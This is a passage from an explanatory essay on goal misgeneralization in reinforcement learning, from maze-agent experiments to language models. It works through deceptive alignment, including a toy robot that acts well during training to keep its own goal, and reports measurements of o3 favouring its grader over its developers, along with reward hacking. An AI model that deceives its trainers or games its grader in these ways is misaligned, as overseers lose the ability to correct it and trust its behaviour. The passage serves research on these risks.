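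Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task, which rules out incompetence. They define a "goal" as a description of behaviour, so the agent need not represent it internally or want it.

### Training on one object, then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's first goal when training gives it a second. Their agents saw images of random mazes on an 8 × 8 grid and moved through them. An agent gained 1 point for reaching an object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The object was a red, blue or black cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 possible objects.

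The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a red or black object. The eight copies each had a different object, one of which could be the original. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Another 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in some of their mazes.

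Each test maze contained two objects. An extra colour and two extra shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which gave 276 pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

None of the 108 agents had ever had to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance of choosing A over B is

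1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% chance that the agent chooses the higher-scoring object. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every pair. In 89.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often.

This accuracy means that an agent's choices were consistent, since a single ranking of the objects accounted for most of them. The scores came from the agent's behaviour in other tests, so the accuracy does not show that the researchers could predict the choices from the agent's training.

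### What survived the second stage

To measure how much an agent valued a feature, such as redness, Brown and Young averaged its scores for all objects with that feature. Shape generally outweighed colour, with exceptions such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which valued red more than diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

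Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in a different maze. They had trained their agent on a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature dominates therefore seems to depend on the objects and the training set-up. Chance could also play a part, because Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random starting point. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trained 100 agents from different starting points on the yellow-line task.

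An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. An agent trained only on the red cross had no such preference. The same pattern appeared across the agents trained in two stages.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This was probably because it already headed for red things, so it could collect the new reward without learning about crosses. Most agents' rewards dropped sharply when the goal changed and then recovered, but some agents whose new goal had a familiar feature showed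 no drop. Similarly, an early shortcut in a classifier suppresses a better rule.

Reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences. Crosses often mattered much less to agents that met them in the second stage than to agents that met them in the first. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences from the training history alone. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten and simulates how training changes them.

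1. The ten numbers determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
2. The values determine the agent's choices. If two objects have values v_A and v_B, the agent reaches A first with probability e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Simulated training adjusts the ten numbers in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A second term, with weight τ, rewards some randomness, so the goal's value stops rising when it reaches 1/τ.
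4. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.

The fitted τ is 0.698, so a goal's value settles at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time.

The process is easy to calculate by hand if training on one feature does not affect the others and all values start at zero. Training then raises the goal's value to 1.43, and the increase is split between the goal's colour and shape in proportion to how fast the network learns each. The fitted learning speeds are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses.

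Suppose an agent trains on a red diamond first. The shortfall is the full 1.43, so red gets 1.43 × 4.5/8.0 = 0.80 and diamonds get the other 0.63. When the goal changes to a red cross, the cross is already worth 0.80 because it is red. The remaining 0.63 must be learned, and red gets another 0.21 of it and crosses get 0.42. The value of diamonds stays at 0.63 because the new goal is not a diamond.

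| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The earlier training on diamonds cuts the value of crosses by more than half. If each two-stage agent must choose between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the one that trained on the red cross last picks the blue cross about 45% of the time, and the one that trained on the red cross first picks it about 63% of the time. The full method also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of others, and it starts from slightly negative values, so its predictions for these agents would differ somewhat.

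This behaviour resembles *blocking* in animal learning. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The method's equations are close to those of the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists use to explain blocking.

The equations also suggest why early values persist. If the second-stage mazes contain only the new goal, an old preference for blue diamonds never reduces the agent's reward, so training does not weaken it. When a maze also contains a worthless object, the equations lower the value of that object's features. The method therefore predicts that the old preference would weaken if unrewarded blue diamonds appeared alongside the red cross.

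### How well the method fits

The researchers fitted one set of 57 numbers, including τ and the learning speeds, to all 298 agents. They measured the error as the average divergence between predicted and observed probabilities, where zero is a perfect match.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Treating all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Using only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
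| Using both stages but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best possible if feature values simply add up | 0.125 |

Again excluding near-ties, the method also correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of cases. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the researchers left out the possibility of reaching neither object. When they fitted the method only to one-stage agents, its error on two-stage agents was 0.185, about half the error from assuming the outcomes were equally likely.

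Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which is good evidence that early training still matters. Ignoring the order of the stages makes almost no difference, partly because order matters mainly when the goals share one feature, which was true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a worthless object. Brown and Young add that their method may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

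### Limits of the maze result

These results may not carry over to language models. The maze agents were small image-processing networks, so nobody could tell them that the goal had changed, and they had no knowledge from text. Brown and Young also note that much longer training might weaken early values. Researchers disagree about whether more capable systems would keep their first goals.

The experiment is also only a partial test of the hypothesised order of learning. The second stage gave the agents a new goal but no information about why the first goal had earned points, and pursuing the first goal did no harm. The experiment therefore does not show agents keeping a goal after learning that they had been wrong.

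Whether a first goal persists also depends on the learning method. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simulated learners that learned a rule of conduct from people, then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. A network that kept replaying all its earlier experience almost always followed the rule. Other networks broke it more than 99% of the time after encountering each situation five more times. Brown and Young's agents learned only from fresh experience, so stored examples cannot explain why their first goals lasted.

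### When better information replaces the proxy

An agent can give up an early proxy if it keeps encountering cases in training where the proxy fails. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an open grid. In one set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest.

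The mouse first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Each of the first two stages lasted a long time and ended quite suddenly, although the mix of episodes stayed the same. Stopping training during the second stage would have produced an agent that pursued the corner. When the cheese was always in the corner, nothing in training pushed the mouse to learn anything else.

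Elliott and colleagues explain the delay as a trade-off between simplicity and performance. In their theory, an idealised learner prefers a simple policy until it has seen about n episodes, where

n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible average score. Measured complexity averaged about 126 in the second stage and 329 in the third. If the corner policy had 0.1 more regret than the cheese policy, the switch would come after about 20,000 episodes; if the gap were 0.01, it would come after about 250,000. These gaps are invented, and nobody has shown exactly how the idealised learner relates to gradient descent, but the formula may explain why a proxy that rarely fails can last a long time.

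Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how often a proxy has to fail during training before agents stop pursuing it. In a similar task with walls, agents given ordinary training chased the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. In another task, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough to separate the two in about 1% of mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved their CoinRun agent.

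Rare failures have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy fails in 1% of mazes, an agent that always follows it loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training agents more often on mazes where they scored far below the best possible score. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese outside the corner. But the method needs a way to find or create such mazes, and the reward in them has to be correct.

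An agent may also end up with both goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, whose training mazes always had the cheese near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Unlike these tasks, one described by Shah and colleagues involved a side effect. Their agent earned a point for each tree it chopped in a small world with room for ten trees. New trees grew more slowly when fewer were left. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 22% with five trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously and the world never reset.

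At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement raised its reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, the trees grew back, and its reward recovered. This fits part of the hypothesised order, because the agent exploited the proxy first and changed its behaviour only after the damage. But a heuristic such as "chop only when there are many trees" would produce the same later behaviour, so the agent may never have learned why the trees disappeared.

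The recovery also depended on the tiny chance of a tree growing on bare ground. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered, because with no trees left it got no more reward to learn from.

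## The dispute over whether goals or understanding come first

The maze agents kept their first goals mainly because later training did not penalise them. A more capable system might keep a first goal even when training would penalise it, by behaving well until training is over. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen. The paper assumes that the system acquires a goal of its own before it understands what training selects for. Other researchers reply that language models gain this understanding first, which would make such deception much less likely.

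### Optimisers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because although it keeps water in a bottle, only its designer did any searching. Most image classifiers don't search internally either.

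Training can also produce a network that runs its own search. The researchers call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. The *base objective* is the measure that training uses, such as reward. Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, because training keeps whatever network scores well. Evolution is a rough analogy. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

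A mesa-optimiser is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other situations. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a system has a mesa-objective. An agent that runs to the right in every level may be searching for the end of the level or following a reflex. The Sokoban agent is a better candidate for having a mesa-objective, because researchers could read plans in its internal activity and change its behaviour by altering those plans.

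### Why the first goal might be a proxy

*The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a companion post by the same researchers, gives several reasons to expect proxies. One is that training selects networks by their behaviour. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that aims for light and an agent that aims for button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, so the data contain evidence about which event matters, but training doesn't favour either agent because both earn the same reward.

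A proxy can also save computation. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. A proxy saves more computation in complex environments, provided it keeps a fairly stable causal link with the base objective. Many proxies fit the training data, so some are likely to be simpler than the objective itself.

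The simulated mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained provides some support for this last reason, since it followed simple policies before complex ones. But it eventually stopped going to the corner, so the result supports the claim that proxies come first, but not that they last.

The post distinguishes several ways for a wrong objective to produce good behaviour, using a cleaning robot:

- The robot aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This cleans the floors in training, but a robot that could scatter the dust again would do so and sweep it up a second time.
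- The robot aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors because that is the easiest source of dust, until it finds the soil in a potted plant.
- The robot aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

The last robot shows that better causal knowledge can make behaviour worse. Its objective was bad, and only a mistake in its model of the world made that objective look good.

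### Two places for knowledge of the objective

With enough training in varied environments, a capable system will probably come to represent the base objective somewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In *internalisation*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In *modelling*, the system's world model comes to include information about the base objective, for instance from text in its input, while the mesa-objective stays the same. The system can then use that information to pursue its mesa-objective.

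Modelling can lead to *deceptive alignment*, in which a system acts during training as if it had the base objective in order to protect a different objective from modification. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that starts in one corner of a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It acts in five episodes, and training can change it only after the first and second. If it goes to B during training, the update makes A its goal from then on.

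| Behaviour in training | Visits to B in training | Visits to B afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to B at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to A both times | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that knows all this will go to A twice and then to B three times. Its training record will be perfect.

Hubinger and colleagues state three conditions for deceptive alignment, and small changes to the example show why each matters:

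- **The objective extends across updates.** If the robot cared only about the current episode, it would go straight to B, and training would correct it.
- **The system knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.** Otherwise it would have no reason to go to A.
- **The system expects the threat of modification to end,** either because training stops or because of something it does itself. If updates followed every episode for ever, the robot could reach B only once, however long it waited.

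The knowledge condition now looks easier to meet than it may have in 2019, because language models' training text includes material about machine learning. OpenAI reports that more capable models also appear more aware of their own situation. The origin of a goal that spans updates is harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear what circumstances would encourage one, but suggest that tasks with consequences lasting from one episode to the next might. A system could not easily discover by trial and error that training will end, so it would have to infer this or start out thinking it possible.

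The researchers argue that partial deception is unstable. A system that sometimes pursues its own goal, or misjudges when it is safe to do so, loses reward, so training keeps changing it. Once it consistently pursues the base objective, its own goal no longer affects its behaviour in training, so training puts little pressure on that goal to change. They describe the goal as "crystallizing". Unlike the maze agents' old preferences, a deceptive system's goal would survive even if training kept presenting situations designed to expose it.

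In this account, as in the hypothesised order of learning, a system learns a proxy before it understands what is wrong with it. The last step differs, because the system's behaviour improves with that understanding only for as long as the improvement serves the proxy.

### The case for understanding first

Critics of this account focus on the order in which a system acquires four things: goal-directed behaviour, a concern for the long term, an understanding of the intended goal, and the knowledge that it is in training. They argue that if the system understands the intended goal before it pursues any goal, gradient descent is unlikely to build a separate proxy, because it can connect the system's decisions to a concept the system already has.

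Language models seem to fit this description. A model that has learned to predict much of the internet should already have a reasonably good concept of following instructions and of basic ethical limits. The maze agents, by contrast, had to learn what a cross was while learning to pursue it.

The argument depends on training cases in which a model with the intended goal and a model that openly follows a proxy would act differently. In each such case, the proxy-following model loses some reward, and training pushes its goal towards the intended one. This correction can work even if a proxy comes first, as long as the model meets enough of these cases before it both has a long-term goal and knows that it is in training. The maze results support this premise on a small scale, since agents stopped following a proxy that failed often enough in training.

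Two models could have the same imperfect understanding of what their developers want but different goals. The first model's goal is to do what it understands the developers to want, and the second's is to make paperclips. The first model cannot distinguish its goal from the developers', so it has no separate goal to hide. Its mistakes will lower its reward, and training will refine its concept of what they want. The paperclip model can distinguish the two goals and can start to imitate good behaviour at once. The concept a model's goal first attaches to may therefore matter more than how much the model understands.

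Developers could respond to this argument by training from the very start on cases that separate the intended goal from likely proxies, and by delaying any training that encourages long-term goals. Hubinger and colleagues considered a different precaution, limiting the system's access to information about the base objective. If the order argument is right, this could backfire, because the model would understand the intended goal later.

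### Objections to the order argument

A network might represent the intended goal accurately in the part that predicts what people want, but use something else in the part that chooses between plans. The coding model is a partial example. Well before it hacked frequently, it could explain that its hacks failed the task, but this knowledge did not make solving the task its aim. However, the tests rewarded hacks as much as correct programs, whereas the order argument assumes that training favours the intended goal over a proxy whenever the two differ. When the researchers switched to the gold reward, hacking almost stopped. This change in behaviour fits the order argument, although it doesn't show what the model's goal was, if it had one.

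Real rewards are often wrong in predictable ways, and this seems to me the most serious objection.

Suppose raters reward the wrong answer in a share *e* of cases, and a model can predict which ones. A model that always does what the developers intended scores at most 1 − *e* on average, while one that gives the answers raters will approve can score 1. With *e* at 5%, training favours pleasing the raters by 0.05 points per answer. Random mistakes would not create this gap, because neither model could anticipate them.

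Pretraining makes the problem worse because a model that has read enough to understand the intended goal has also read a lot about people's biases. Defenders of the order argument accept this risk but classify it separately, because a model that pleases its raters needs no hidden long-term goal and so is not deceptively aligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. This is a fair reply about deceptive alignment, but the developer still has a model that pursues a proxy it fully understands.

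It is also unclear how well a model has to understand the intended goal. If a rough idea is enough, the model would still be pursuing a proxy, because the rough idea is itself one. Defenders answer that the model would pursue its best current estimate of the intended goal, so its goal would improve as the estimate did. This works if the network's goal and its concept are one representation, but if the goal is a separate copy, the concept could improve while the goal stayed crude. A model might also refine its idea in a direction that people would not have chosen.

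Another objection is that there are vastly more wrong goals than right ones, so training might land on a wrong one even if it slightly favours the right one. Defenders reply that a model without long-term goals cannot yet be deceptive, so most wrong goals would show up as mistakes in training. This reply depends on the training cases exposing those mistakes and the scoring penalising them.

### Shard theory and the baby's juice

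Both sides of this dispute tend to picture a system with a single goal. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an alternative called *shard theory*. It is mainly a theory of how people acquire values, but its proponents hope it will also explain AI systems trained with rewards. It defines a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. A *shard* is a group of such influences that grew out of similar past rewards.

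The theory assumes that most of the brain's fine wiring starts out roughly random, that the brain learns by predicting what it will experience next, and that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. Its main example is a baby who likes juice:

1. The baby happens to drink from a pouch, and the sweet taste triggers a reward. This strengthens a reflex to reach for any pouch in front of her. She has no idea where juice is when she can't see it.
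2. By predicting what she will see, she gradually builds a model of the room. One day there is juice behind her, and she happens to turn round, see it and drink. The reward strengthens turning round when her model places juice behind her.
3. She learns to plan. The juice shard now favours plans that her model predicts will lead to juice, and competes with shards that favour other things, such as staying near a friendly adult.

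The baby ends up valuing juice rather than the reward signal in her brain, because the thoughts that led to the reward were about juice. As an adult, she could understand that an electrode implanted in her brain would trigger the same signal directly. Her juice shard would weigh against getting the implant, since people with such electrodes would probably drink less juice.

In this story, a heuristic comes before the causal model, as in the hypothesised order, but the learner then uses the model to pursue what the heuristic already favours. The baby learns where juice is and becomes better at getting it, and this knowledge gives her no reason to stop seeking it. Proponents add that values which form early steer a learner towards experiences that strengthen them, so a good early value could become entrenched just as a bad one could. The maze agents showed a simple version of this effect when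 an existing preference for red reduced how much they learned about crosses.

### Objections to shard theory

Some behaviour seems to appear without the history of rewards needed to learn it. Salt-starved rats are drawn to a cue that predicts extremely salty water, and many animals care for their first offspring immediately after birth. Proponents of a theory based only on reward and prediction accept that a theory with hard-wired mechanisms predicts these observations better.

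Critics with a background in neuroscience add that shard theory covers only part of human learning. The learning it describes resembles conditioning, in which a cue or action becomes attractive because a reward followed it. But people also plan using what others tell them, and they imitate others from infancy. For example, someone on a diet can resist juice they find attractive, then relax the diet after hearing that dieting may harm their mental health. Pope and Turner acknowledge that they leave out imitation, culture and moral reflection.

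The theory may also fit too many facts. Its proponents use it to explain why people would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child in front of them but give less to save a distant one. They argue that past rewards for helping mostly came from people who were present, so the helpful shard is most active face to face. This is plausible, but the behaviour was well known before the theory. Pope and Turner show that the theory rules some things out with the invented example of people made timid by tall sunflowers, which no ordinary history of rewards would produce. A stronger test would be to predict an unknown preference from a known history, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents.

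Unlike the baby, who reaches for juice before she has a model of the room, a language model has read about juice, rooms and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about a grader from the start. If thoughts about the grader lead to reward, training can strengthen them, just as the baby's reward strengthened her thoughts about juice. Shard theory's own mechanism could then produce a model that pursues reward.

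*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses a similar idea that does not depend on the baby's history. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its behaviour, often only in certain contexts. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection in training. Whether a pattern concerned with the grader gains more influence than one concerned with the task is then an empirical question.

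### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured *reward-seeking* in OpenAI's o3 in their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards through habits alone does not count as reward-seeking.

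Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a model with the intended goal, because both act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore created a conflict between the grader's preferences and the developers'. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of artificial documents written like ordinary text. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

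A model that gives the grader and the leaders equal weight should behave the same under both sets of documents. If it follows the grader more, it should break the promise more often when it believes the grader wants the task completed.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
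| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The difference is more informative than the rates themselves, because the documents could affect honesty in general. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke far fewer promises than the original. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent, regardless of who was said to prefer it.

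The team used documents because a statement in the prompt might look false or like a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A model that does this may be pleasing a different grader, the one it thinks is running the test.

The team also used preferences with no moral content, such as whether code should use double quotes. They measured three of these features across 14 coding evaluations and compared the copies on a log-odds scale:

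gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is how often a copy uses a feature when the grader is said to prefer it, and p₂ is how often it does so when the other authority is. On this scale, the gap in the honesty task would be about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. Across the coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour rose during training, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

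When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learned better from documents, but it doesn't rule it out, because a model that gave users and developers equal weight would show no gap however well it learned from the documents.

In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. This supports the idea that reward hacking can teach a model to attend to its evaluator in general, as well as teaching it particular tricks.

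### What the experiment implies for each position

The o3 result fits the knowledge condition for deceptive alignment, because the late checkpoint acted on information about what its grader rewarded even when its developers wanted something else. It does not show that the model had a goal that spanned updates, or that it expected modification to end. Højmark and colleagues distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, in which approval is the final goal, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, in which approval protects some other goal. Deceptive alignment is instrumental, but their method measures the two kinds together, since both make a model follow its grader when one is present.

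The result weakens the more hopeful conclusion of the order argument. The early checkpoint had already learned from vast amounts of text what honesty and instructions are, yet further training made the model more likely to side with the grader over the developers, as the objection about flawed rewards predicts. The result also limits how much it helps to add cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy. A model that correctly anticipates its grader gets full reward on every such case, so training does not penalise it.

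The finding counts against a strong version of shard theory, which holds that reward-trained systems pursue the things that led to reward and never the reward process itself. It fits a weaker version, in which attention to the grader is one of several context-dependent influences on behaviour. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in particular situations. A model might seek reward on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

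The o3 checkpoints came from a single run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these rates do not describe the model that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The difference might come from the amount or variety of training, or from some detail of the replication.

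### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures on a trait so that researchers can tell which of them makes an unwanted trait spread. The researchers tested it on a range of training set-ups and models.

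*Physics of RL* presents an earlier toy model of one possible pressure, the variety of the training. It hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Enough variety could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it was very rare at the start. The boundary between cases where it became dominant and cases where it did not was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

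A simpler calculation, separate from that model, shows how such a boundary can arise. Suppose training covers N environments equally often. Each environment has its own heuristic, which earns full reward there and none elsewhere. A general strategy of working out what the grader rewards earns full reward in every environment. All other behaviour earns nothing.

While a strategy makes up only a small share x of attempts, basic reinforcement learning increases that share at a rate of about kx², where k depends on the learning rate. One factor of x arises because training can reinforce only the attempts that occur, and the other because the same push adds more to a strategy that is already common. A heuristic gets this push in only one environment out of N, so its rate is kx²/N. If the heuristics start with a share q and the general strategy with a share p, the times they need to take over are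 roughly

N/(kq) for a heuristic and 1/(kp) for the general strategy.

Models therefore learn the general strategy first if N is greater than q/p. If they try the right heuristic in 10% of attempts and reason about the grader in 0.1%, they learn the general strategy first when there are more than 100 environments. If the rate of reasoning about the grader is only 0.01%, there must be more than 1,000. This boundary is also a straight line on logarithmic axes.

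A model trained in few environments learns heuristics that earn most of the available reward, so it has little more to gain from learning the general strategy. Similarly, a classifier that has learned a shortcut gets little training signal for learning a better rule. This supports the premise that simple heuristics come first in narrow training. It also suggests that a developer who adds environments to remove narrow proxies may favour a broader proxy.

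But doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so variety helps it just as much against narrow heuristics. Suppose a model starts by pursuing the intended task in a fraction a of attempts and trying to please the grader in a fraction p, and predictable grading errors reduce the reward for the intended task to 1 − e. The intended task then takes the lead if a(1 − e) is greater than p. If a is 10%, e is 5% and p is 1%, the intended task wins easily at first, by 9.5% to 1%.

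Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of advantage "rich-get-richer". Geodesic studies the dispositions a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. If those dispositions largely determine which strategy grows, the order argument gains some support, but only if pretraining makes a model inclined to do the intended task, not just able to describe it.

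The goal a model learns first may not last. As long as the grader makes predictable errors, aiming for a high score earns slightly more reward than aiming to do the intended task, so training keeps reinforcing it. This effect is weak when the errors are few or when the model's reasoning seldom involves the grader, so the change could take a long time to appear. The rise in o3's reward-seeking is compatible with such a slow shift, but it could also have come from the growing variety of strategies the model could carry out. Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one checkpoint on the same environments with different rates of predictable grading error, and repeating the contrasting-documents test as training continued.
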